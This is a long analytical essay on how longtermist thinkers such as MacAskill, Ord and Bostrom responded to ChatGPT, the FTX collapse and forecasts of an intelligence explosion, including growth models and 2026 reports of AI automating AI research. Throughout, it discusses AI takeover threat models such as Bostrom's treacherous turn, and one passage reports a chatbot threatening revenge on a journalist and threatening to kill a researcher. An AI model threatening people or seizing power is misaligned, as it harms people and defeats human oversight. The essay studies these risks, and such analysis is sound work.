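The philosopher Kieran Setiya reviewed the book for the *Boston Review*. According to City Journal, he found it natural to think that an event that killed 99 per cent of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone. Parfit had used a similar comparison to argue that extinction would be far worse. Setiya imagined the longtermist as someone who is trapped on a tiny island and whose choices decide whether a vast continent will be fit to live in, and he called the responsibility awful. But he thought MacAskill's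 arguments for putting humanity's long-term survival above preventing suffering and death in the near future were "shaky".

Alexander had a similar reaction to the chapter on population ethics. He preferred to give up the idea that creating happy people is good, even if that was slightly awkward, because accepting it seemed to lead to a world crammed with barely happy people. Someone who agrees with him still has reason to prevent an AI from killing everyone alive now, and can also object to a permanent tyranny, because the people who live under it will exist and will suffer. But that person would not accept the enormous extra weight that longtermists give to extinction because of all the people who would never be born.

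Some general reviewers wrote more about MacAskill's motives and authority than about his arguments on AI. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* described his good future as one in which economic growth, pursued even at great sacrifice, produces AI that fuels a conquest of the cosmos. This description overlooks how unsure he was about speeding up AI. In *The Long Long Long Run*, Reich and Manuali suggested that he had weakened the logic of his case to make it acceptable to a wide audience, and asked whether philosophers should be salespeople. MacAskill had been fairly open about choosing his message with its reception in mind, so the remaining question is whether that choice misled anyone.

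The philosopher Joshua Stein thought MacAskill exaggerated how much longtermists knew. In his review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, he tested this view on pandemics, a subject he had studied. MacAskill was proud that Open Philanthropy had started to fund pandemic preparedness in 2015 and had since given more than $100 million. Stein replied that public health experts had warned of a pandemic since the 1990s and that President Bush had announced a $7 billion plan in 2005. Stein claimed that the passages on AI contained similar mistakes but gave no examples, so his review is a reason to check those passages but provides little evidence against them.

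### Which objections depend on AI

Better evidence about AI could answer some of these objections and would leave others untouched.

| Objection | Reviewer | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover is much likelier than 3 per cent | Lifland | Probability |
| Stagnation is much less likely than 35 per cent | Lifland | Probability |
| People will probably fail to set an AI's goals at all | Piper | Probability |
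| No single power is likely to conquer the world | Hanson | Probability |
| Readers can't tell what longtermists prioritise | Lifland | Presentation |
| The book offers too few examples of what to do | Alexander | Presentation |
| Concern for the audience weakened the argument | Reich and Manuali | Presentation |
| A guardian against lock-in could cause lock-in | Hanson | Holds whatever AI does |
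| The three premises don't make the future a key priority | Plant | Holds whatever AI does |
| Failing to create happy people is not a great loss | Alexander | Holds whatever AI does |

The charge of special pleading is hard to classify. Plant meant it as a general point about people who think their own time is unique, but he would presumably have to withdraw it if someone used AGI to make their rule permanent. Emba's complaint about rigour is also partly about presentation, although MacAskill would have needed much better evidence than anyone had to supply the missing odds of success.

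Plant took the release of GPT-4 as a reason to think about AGI now, but not as a reason to become a longtermist. In his view, people already had reason to care about MacAskill's main priorities, including AI, pandemics and war, for their own sake. More impressive AI systems could therefore weaken his doubts about AGI while strengthening his belief that people can have reason to worry about it without being longtermists.

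## Longtermist writing after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the FTX collapse, late 2022 to 2024

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Because the two events were less than three weeks apart, it is hard to tell which of them caused a given change in longtermist writing over the next two years. Either could have led people to talk more about AI and less about the distant future, because ChatGPT made AI look urgent and the FTX collapse made longtermism look bad.

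### What the FTX collapse did to longtermist writing

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave money to longtermist projects through the FTX Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy described as a large funder in several areas where it also made grants. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by half around this time and then recovered half of the loss, so money for longtermist work would probably have been scarcer even without the fraud at FTX.

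MacAskill had advised the fund and publicly praised Bankman-Fried. He later wrote that over a million people had lost money and that the collapse had disrupted dozens of projects that were counting on FTX grants. The episode damaged the reputation of the people arguing that future people matter and that AI might take over, but it has no bearing on whether those claims are true.

The FTX collapse also affected who was making longtermist arguments. MacAskill decided to say nothing more about FTX until an independent investigation was over, and in 2023 he told EA Forum readers that he was starting to post more. The best-known advocate of longtermism was therefore fairly quiet in the months after ChatGPT came out, when public interest in AI was growing quickly. If lock-in seemed to drop out of the discussion in early 2023, one reason may be that MacAskill, who had talked about it most, was dealing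 with a scandal.

### Alexander's case for leaving out the far future

Some effective altruists already wanted to talk less about longtermism before FTX failed. Alexander posted *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* on the EA Forum seven months earlier, on 6 April 2022, and cited the FTX Future Fund as one example of the word's growing popularity.

Alexander thought a warning about existential risk would persuade more people because it doesn't ask them to accept a disputed moral theory first. Someone who hears that they should care about the year 30,000 may reply that nobody can know how our actions will affect it, and the conversation never gets to AI. He wanted people to argue about whether there is a high chance that we will all die soon, which he considered the most important thing to clear up. He also expected fewer complaints that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now.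 He made an exception for philosophers and thought they should say so if longtermism is what really motivates them.

His stronger claim was that longtermism rarely changes what anyone should do. To find a case where it does, he imagined a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who ignores future generations would be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. But Alexander admitted that he had to invent the first option to make the two equal, because nobody can save a billion people from poverty with certainty.

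The journalist Matthew Yglesias took a similar position in the Slow Boring article *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, subtitled "Trying to curb existential risk seems important even without big philosophy ideas".

Several readers replied to Alexander that the two views agree only if the risk is high. One argued that if the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years were 1 in 1,000, longtermists would still consider it among the most important problems, but people who discount the future might not. Another pointed out that refuges and plans for rebuilding civilisation make more sense to people who think that losing the last 1 per cent of humanity is far worse than losing any other 1 per cent. A third thought that longtermists want the risk to fall and stay low forever, whereas someone who cares about people alive today only needs it to stay low for their lifetimes.

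Alexander's wording is also a problem, because "existential risk" refers to the distant future just as much as "longtermism" does. Something like "imminent risk of human extinction" would fit his argument better.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not.

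The letter's notes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, so longtermist work had some influence on it. But its case for a pause did not depend on longtermism, since people who give no thought to the far future could share all of its concerns. It raised the prospect of machines that spread propaganda, take people's jobs, outnumber and replace humans, or lead to a loss of control over civilisation.

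On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord recalled that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, had each expressed deep concern about AI earlier that month, and that they then signed the statement along with many other eminent people. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, later issued a similar statement. Ord said that existential risk from AI had finally gone from "a speculative academic concern" to a major topic in global governance.

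The statement was close to what Alexander had recommended a year earlier, and the response to it fits his view that people can take the risk seriously without far-future ethics. The response is much weaker evidence that his framing persuaded people. Nobody offered a longtermist version to the same people at the same time, and by May 2023 anyone could try ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio also had more authority on AI than any philosopher. Many of the signatories had probably changed their minds because of the models, in which case the wording mattered mainly because it gave them something they could all agree to.

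The statement's short wording left out the kind of lock-in that had worried MacAskill in 2022, because a dictator who used obedient AI to rule forever would not cause extinction.

### Where the two arguments come apart

The pause letter also helps test Alexander's stronger claim, that longtermism hardly ever changes what people should do. Delaying AI harms some people alive now, who will die before they can benefit from it.

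Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths once it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a six-month delay would lead to about 3 million deaths that AI could have prevented. For someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. A ten-year delay would lead to 60 million such deaths and would have to lower the chance by 0.75 points. The one-tenth figure is invented, but with any other figure, a longer delay would still have to lower the chance of extinction by more to be worth it.

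Longtermists would accept a much smaller reduction in either case, because they also count all the people who would never be born. Anyone who thinks AI is quite dangerous should probably support a useful six-month pause, whatever they believe about the far future. But two people who agree completely about the risk could still disagree about a pause of ten or fifty years. Alexander's claim holds for precautions that require little sacrifice and gets less plausible as the sacrifice grows.

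### Ord's second look at the risks

Ord gave the talk *The Precipice Revisited* at a conference of effective altruists on 4 February 2024. He covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, then discussed changes in AI technology, in competition between AI companies and in government.

When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the leading systems in AGI research were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to win however hard an opponent tried to stop them. It was easy to see how such an agent could become the machine in Bostrom's story. Language models such as ChatGPT were not inherently agents, so the scenario Ord had taken from Bostrom and Yudkowsky "doesn't directly apply", which he called a big deal. He also expected people to be able to build powerful agents out of language models, but thought they might now have a choice about whether to do so. Developers could first build an aligned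 AGI that wasn't an agent and use it to help make agents safe, or governments could ban advanced agents and still let people benefit from other systems.

Language models had also been trained on something like a trillion words, including a huge amount of fiction in which people judge one another for what they do to each other. The game-playing systems had no information about human values, and it was very unclear how anyone could teach them. Ord concluded that the problem had shifted from getting enough information about ethics into AI systems to "making them care". This is progress, though less than it may sound, since the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn also has exact information about what people want from it.

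Ord also had a more tentative reason for hope. He thought language models might rise quickly towards human level and then plateau, or improve more slowly once developers turned to other kinds of training. Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would shoot past the range of human abilities because nothing is special about that range, but it is special for a system that learns from human writing, because the text it learns from is at that level. Much of Bostrom's argument depends on a very fast takeoff, and a slowdown near human level would weaken the case for one. Ord's argument applies only as long as systems learn mostly from human text.

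Ord was much gloomier about competition. Training had become so expensive that AI labs that had once been fairly academic and cautious depended on large companies for computing power, and those companies wanted products quickly. In early 2023 Microsoft tried to take the search market from Google with a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thought the chatbot was simulating a vengeful character, not really trying to get revenge. He worried instead that the biggest companies in the world were now racing, and that they would push the labs to take more risks and make it harder for the labs to stop if a system looked too dangerous.

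Government action had improved the outlook. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and issued an executive order on AI safety a year later. Britain held a summit at which 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

Ord concluded that the new kind of model had mixed effects, the racing was bad and the governance was good. His estimates of existential risk, including the 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, had not "moved that far".

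Ord pointed out that he usually rounds his estimates to the nearest factor of ten. If he applied that rule strictly, 1 in 10 would cover anything from about 3 to 32 per cent, so his real estimate could have doubled without changing the rounded figure. Still, after seeing ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a chatbot that threatened its users, he said there was no clear direction for the overall risk.

The models did change what Ord said about pandemics. He thought they could make it easier to learn how to engineer and release new pathogens. This danger comes from people misusing AI, so it has little to do with takeover. He saw AI as speeding up an existing trend, in which advances in biology soon become available to people with less skill and simpler equipment.

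Ord ended with existential security, his term for a future in which existential risk is low and stays low. He expected the norms, treaties and institutions this requires to take decades to build. Someone who worried about extinction only for the sake of people alive now would have less reason to plan that far ahead, so he was still writing as a longtermist, even though AI had become an immediate concern.

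### Deep Utopia

In March 2024 Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives if AI went well. It assumes that developers have solved alignment, people govern the technology reasonably wisely, and machines can do everything better than humans.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In the shallow version, machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with leisure. In the deep version, even most leisure loses its practical point. A person who exercises to stay fit could take a drug that works better, and a machine might look after a parent's children better than she does. Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain, including pleasure, rich experiences, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and goals that people set for themselves. A golfer, for example, can't let a robot put the ball in the hole, because her goal is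 to do it herself with a club.

*Deep Utopia* shows that Bostrom, the leading writer on AI takeover, also cared about how good the future would be after people had avoided one. The book is not a forecast, so it doesn't show that he had stopped worrying about takeover. It is also weak evidence that the new models changed his interests, because he had published *Letter from Utopia*, a short piece about how good life could become, in 2008. MacAskill's low estimate for the value of an average surviving future also depends on how good the future could be, since judging how far such a future falls short requires some idea of the best one. Bostrom mostly asks what would make an individual's life worth living, while MacAskill is more concerned with who would have the power to decide what the future looks like.

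### MacAskill in 2023 and 2024

MacAskill's clearest statements on AI in these two years are in short posts and comments on the EA Forum. In 2023 he wrote that the previous couple of years had "significantly increased" his credence that AI would cause explosive growth within 20 years. He called human extinction caused by AI an obvious challenge, then discussed other challenges that would remain even if people avoided extinction. In another comment that year he said he had moved a lot towards expecting transformative AI within a decade, though he still gave longer timelines significant probability.

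Readers of *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a forum post from September 2023, discussed a comment in which he said he was "very worried" about the next five to ten years in AI. He wanted significantly more resources for AI safety, but he also thought it should have its own movement because he was afraid it would end up "eating EA". He valued a movement that asks how to do the most good and considers several answers, partly because AI progress might slow or the case for AI safety might turn out to be wrong in important ways. He had also felt social pressure within effective altruism to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and disliked it. The comment suggests that he had not come to accept Lifland's figure of 35 per cent.

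In early 2024, MacAskill announced what he planned to work on next in *William_MacAskill's Quick takes*, his page of short forum posts. He thought AI might well lead to explosive technological growth within ten years, which he compared to 11th-century Europe having to absorb a thousand years of discoveries in a few years. People would have to decide quickly what rights to give digital beings, who should control an automated army and how to divide the resources of space. Most of the effort so far had gone into alignment, but these decisions would remain even if alignment succeeded.

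He judged that governing explosive growth was about as important as alignment, much more neglected and not dramatically harder to make progress on, so an extra person could do even more good there than in alignment. He planned to spend 80 per cent of his time on such questions and the rest on supporting people and organisations in effective altruism. He also saw a connection with safety, because countries that could count on sharing power after someone built superintelligence would have less reason to race for it and cut corners.

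In these posts MacAskill gave no new probability for takeover to replace the 3 per cent in *What We Owe the Future*. His estimate may well have risen, since takeover becomes more likely if transformative AI does. But even if he had become certain that transformative AI would arrive this century, the figures Lifland drew from the book would put takeover at only about 9 per cent, unless he had also changed his mind about how hard AI is to control. In these years he wrote mostly about how soon AI would arrive. He explained the change in his work more fully to 80,000 Hours in 2025.

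### What the new models can explain

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the most likely explanation for the change in public opinion. The FTX collapse can't explain why Hinton and Bengio warned about AI or why governments held summits. But the two models don't explain all of the government action, since the American export controls, which Ord treats as the start of serious government action, came a month before ChatGPT.

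MacAskill attributed his new plans to recent progress in AI and to economic models of how AI could speed up growth. This is good evidence that AI progress mattered to him, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT did, because the "couple of years" he mentioned in 2023 began around 2021. He was also already worried before the jump about what would happen after people solved alignment.

*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a later forum essay, describes a shift among longtermists over the previous few years, away from extinction and towards dangers that need not kill everyone, such as extreme concentration of power. According to the essay, there is fairly little written argument for the shift, apart from a paper by MacAskill, and some of the reasons may be sociological. Public attention was moving towards extinction, so if longtermists had been reacting only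 to the same news as everyone else, one would expect them to have talked about it more, as the signatories did in May 2023.

An author's reason for dropping the word "longtermism" is the hardest thing to explain. Someone who wrote only about AI risk in 2023 might have been keeping a distance from FTX, following Alexander's advice, or acting on a belief that AI was coming so soon that the distant future no longer needed a mention. The article would read much the same in each case. Asking the author would help, but people are usually more willing to say that new evidence changed their minds than to admit embarrassment.

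## MacAskill's turn to the intelligence explosion, 2025

In March 2025 MacAskill explained more fully why he had turned to AI, telling 80,000 Hours that he took "really quite seriously" the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and of an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. That month he also published a long paper with Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at Forethought, a research centre on AI strategy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that preventing an AI takeover is only one of the things people should do to prepare.

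### Why he changed his mind

The most obvious reason for MacAskill's turn was progress in AI. When he looked into short timelines around 2017, he had little evidence beyond arguments. By 2025 some models did fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the ability that matters most if AI is to speed up its own development. Researchers had also documented how quickly computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were growing.

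MacAskill also argued for expecting fast progress over the next five to ten years in particular. AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, and investment can increase that much only once. This resembles the reasoning in one of the Open Philanthropy reports that Karnofsky had used in 2021. In 2019 MacAskill had been suspicious of any claim to live at a special time, but he now had a specific reason to think that the next decade was unusual, at least for AI.

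He also changed his mind about how to reason. His old doubts rested on the observations that most times in history aren't crucial and that technology has advanced at a fairly steady rate for a hundred years. Forecasters call this kind of reasoning from long-run averages the outside view. The inside view uses how a process works to predict where it will lead. MacAskill's example was the coronavirus in early 2020. People who took its exponential growth seriously could see that it was about to change the world, even though that meant many steadier trends would break.

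Since 2017 MacAskill had been keeping informal track of which approach predicted better. He thought that a number of people in and around his community had used the inside view to make correct predictions about the pandemic, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some had bet money on their views and done far better than the market.

This is suggestive evidence, but it's easy to fool oneself with a record like this. MacAskill kept it in his head, wished he had kept it more formally, and gave no count of the inside-view predictions that failed. He may also have come to trust these people because they had been right. He was open about the main evidence against him, which is that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, don't share many of his views. They tend to rely on the outside view, and their records are better documented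 than those of the group he sided with.

Some of MacAskill's reasons for this turn were unrelated to forecasts. He had attended seminars on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating, because he didn't expect such speculative work to have much effect. The work became very influential, and he hoped that early work on other neglected problems could be too. The research also suited a philosopher, since it was messy and often involved ethics.

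### From 25-fold growth to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would still have thought and argued at their usual speed, as if they had lived through those hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

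They think something like this is likely because AI research effort, meaning the amount of useful thinking AI systems contribute to research, is growing far faster than human research effort.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Human research effort | about 4% |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4.5-fold |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3-fold |
| Computation available for running models | 2.5-fold |

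More computation and better algorithms increase "effective" training more than tenfold a year. Developers can use this to build smarter models or to make a model of the same ability cheaper to run. The price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) in less than three years, or roughly tenfold a year. With 2.5 times as much computation for running models each year, companies could also run about 25 times as many copies each year. Including the improvements developers make after the main training might raise that figure to 75.

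MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, because it grows by 2,400 per cent a year and human effort by 4 per cent. It is fairer to compare doubling times. AI effort doubles roughly every eleven weeks and human effort every 18 years, so by this measure AI effort grows about 80 times faster, which is still a huge difference. If AI started with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, it would match the world's ten million human researchers in about 17 months and the thinking power of all eight billion people in about three and a half years.

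More research effort doesn't produce progress in proportion. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, and each field gets harder as people use up its easier discoveries. The footnotes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* handle both effects with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent on S allows for duplication, and the exponent on A allows for problems getting harder. When effort grows by 4 per cent a year, growth in technology settles at 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress as a hundred years at this rate.

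To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5 per cent a year. Research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year, or about 29-fold over the decade (1.4^10), to keep up with the increasing difficulty. By the end of the decade, effort must be about 620 times its original level (21.5 × 29).

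Their conservative scenario goes far beyond this. It begins once AI can do almost all the thinking that research involves, and assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger and that AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year and the computation for running models doubles, so research effort grows 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold over ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would produce more than three hundred years of progress, though solving the equation in continuous time gives closer to 280. A later passage puts the conservative increase at ten billion, apparently by mistake, but either number is much larger than 620.

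The margin is so large that errors in the growth rates hardly matter. The argument depends far more on whether AI can replace human researchers and whether a shortage of thinking holds technology back. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match human research effort within two decades, and possibly much sooner. They cite benchmark results as support, but admit that benchmarks use well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while researchers have to choose their own questions and may wait days for a result.

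### What could slow it down

Research also needs laboratories, machines and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust the equation by assuming that thinking accounts for 70 per cent of what goes into research and that the supply of everything else stays fixed. The requirement then rises from about 620 to about 7,400, and they allow for 10,000. The figure in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

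But their adjustment assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. If a laboratory needs thinkers and machines in fairly fixed proportions, then beyond some point adding more thinkers will achieve almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could design far better experiments, get more out of existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories. This all seems plausible, but nobody has seen what happens when the supply of thinking grows a millionfold without similar growth in the number of laboratories.

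In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a more troublesome version of this objection, raised by the economist Phil Trammell. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Extra researchers will take on the work that can be done in parallel, until hardly any of it is left. In an equation that reflects this, a ten million-fold increase in effort raises the growth of technology from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. That is about 13 times the old rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case "no longer seems clear", especially since the equation ignores that discoveries get harder.

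The concession should probably go further, because effort reaches ten million times its original level only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily until then, the equation gives about 70 years of progress in that decade rather than a century. That pace would still overwhelm most governments, so the case for preparing doesn't depend on reaching a full century of progress.

Progress would also be uneven. AI could transform mathematics quickly, but new drugs would still need human trials, and MacAskill remarked that an ideal study of how early diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. He and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields, so slow ones don't hold back the total. They partly acknowledge a problem with this reply, which is that a very productive sector can shrink as a share of the economy, so its later gains count for less. Farming employed a large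 share of American workers in 1900 and now accounts for less than 1 per cent of output. An enormous advance in mathematics with little change in medicine might average out to "a century of progress", but most people would not take the phrase to mean that.

When the interviewer asked for the best arguments against his view, MacAskill gave two. AI might excel at subjects like mathematics but take a long time to learn everything a scientist does, so humans would remain a bottleneck. Or people might not want such rapid change and might stop it, perhaps through many small restrictions rather than a grand treaty. Countries often act alike without a world government forcing them to. After the scientist He Jiankui produced genetically edited twins, there was a worldwide outcry and China imprisoned him. Nobody clones humans either, although the technology has existed for some time.

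MacAskill found the second argument stronger, but he expected it to postpone the explosion rather than prevent it, because as technology improves, it gets easier for any one of many countries to break ranks, and the pressure to do so grows. He may be right, but a long delay would matter a great deal to someone preparing for the next five years. The paper's forecast applies only if people keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down.

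### Feedback loops

The calculation so far assumes that AI doesn't speed up its own development. If it does, progress could be much faster, as in Bostrom's account of a fast takeoff. In a software feedback loop, the gains come only from better algorithms running on the same chips.

A technology can help its own inventors without starting an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, which presumably saved time for the Xerox staff designing its successors. The effect faded almost at once. Similarly, the first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, which might then improve its successor by a factor of only 1.5. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, doubling the research effort must at least double the quality of the software, and this must hold through many doublings.

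In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether AI that improves AI software could set off a self-sustaining loop of progress. They also consider two obstacles that smarter AI might not remove: finding better algorithms may require ever more computing power for experiments, and each new system takes time to train. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that Tom Davidson, whose modelling he considered the most thorough, was only "50/50" on whether the loop would sustain itself. Even if it did, Davidson expected it to stop well short of the theoretical limit, perhaps after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, which MacAskill compared to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

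MacAskill thought other people paid too little attention to an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build factories that build more AI and robots. He considered it more certain than the software loop. Two automated factories produce twice as much as one, and if the AI systems they produce make the next factories even slightly more efficient, growth accelerates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that a $100,000 robot could replace labour worth $250,000 a year, because it would work about five times as many hours as a person. It would then pay for itself in under six months. They thought output might eventually double even faster, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week.

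That is very far from today's general-purpose robots, whose dexterity they compare to an extremely drunk person's. MacAskill feared that the industrial explosion would favour dictatorships, which can force people to save and invest and can ignore environmental rules. It could therefore change which political system dominates the world even if nobody used AI to seize power.

### What AI was doing for AI research by late 2026

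The best evidence about the software loop comes from inside AI companies. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI systems did 26 per cent of its AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both reports appear in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing for policymakers by the AI governance institute GovAI.

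These reports show that automation is increasing quickly, but research may speed up much less. Suppose AI does 26 per cent of a project instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest. The project then takes 74 per cent of the original time, so it goes only about 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic treats the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one as an important threshold. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe it had reached this point. It then let METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, spend 11 weeks inside the company checking the claim. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's findings. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves.) METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as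 fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

METR ruled out greater computing power as the cause. It thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough was unlikely to explain why the faster pace had lasted so long, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On these numbers, Anthropic would have been progressing at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

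Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report on the same findings, puts the speed-up at 1.9 times since October 2025. It reports that METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress over the next year, but judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of training.

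The findings support MacAskill's view that AI can accelerate AI research, and they count against the expectation that no such effect would appear for decades. They don't establish a self-sustaining loop. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. A one-off gain in productivity would also make scores rise faster, but the new rate would then stay constant. In a self-sustaining loop the rate should keep increasing, and one increase isn't enough to establish whether it will.

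Opinion was already divided before METR published its report. On 27 September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) gave a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement. A day later, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from AI pioneers and executives about an intelligence explosion. After METR's report, several forecasters shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought they were moving in the right direction but that some were overreacting. He put the chance of AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

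MacAskill and Moorhouse's main claim is about technology in general, so none of this tests it. A company that improves its models twice as fast hasn't doubled the rate of progress in medicine or energy, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast requires a tenfold increase in that rate across the economy. Their conservative scenario also doesn't depend on the software loop. If Anthropic's progress levelled off, the loop would look less likely, but AI might still replace most human researchers later.

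### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for the most important decisions that people would have to make in such a period. MacAskill said in the interview that the term is broader than existential risk and covers any development where society's response significantly changes the expected value of present and future lives. He suggested that a change of 0.1 per cent might count as significant.

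*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover first among its challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of something like Bostrom's treacherous turn and think the risk deserves far more attention than it gets, but they give it only a few paragraphs because others have already written so much about it. Value lock-in, the main context in which *What We Owe the Future* discussed AI, is now one of about ten challenges.

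Another danger is human takeover, which an army of obedient drones and robots would make easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive earlier than AI takeover, since it's surely easier for AI systems to seize power with the help of people who already have some power. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he considered the two dangers about equally important, whereas in 2022 he had been much more worried about bad human values than about misaligned AI.

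Some challenges come from new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold an insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth. A much bigger industrial base could also produce far larger nuclear arsenals, which they think would make a catastrophic nuclear winter much more likely than it is with today's stockpiles.

Space could give one country lasting dominance without a war. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so whoever first builds industry beyond Earth could become far richer than everyone else combined. Star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers could keep them indefinitely. In this scenario, a brief lead in technology becomes permanent, as in MacAskill's earlier work on lock-in, but through control of resources rather than people's values.

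"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also asks what people would owe to digital beings if some turned out to be conscious. Refusing them any rights might be a terrible injustice. But if every copy of an AI system had a vote, most political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest. Giving AI systems rights might reduce their incentive to seize power by force, or it might make a takeover easier by giving them more power to begin with.

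Longtermists had discussed many of these problems long before 2025, usually as concerns for the distant future. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an intelligence explosion "turns far-future or sci-fi sounding issues into matters of near-term concern". Their paper is therefore good evidence that MacAskill's timelines had become much shorter, but weaker evidence that he had changed his mind about what matters.

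### Which problems can wait for aligned AI

A simple objection to preparing for all these challenges is that people should work on alignment and leave the rest until later. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and humans will no longer be able to solve the other problems. If it is aligned, it can solve them better than humans could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait. There isn't much point in searching by hand for drug candidates that AI will find quickly. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably arrive late in the intelligence explosion.

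Other problems will arrive before anyone has a superintelligence to help solve them. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. When superintelligence arrived, that group would control it, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that the best chance to deal with a later problem sometimes comes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders often stay in office for years. People who want responsible leaders in charge during an intelligence explosion may therefore have to choose them before it begins.

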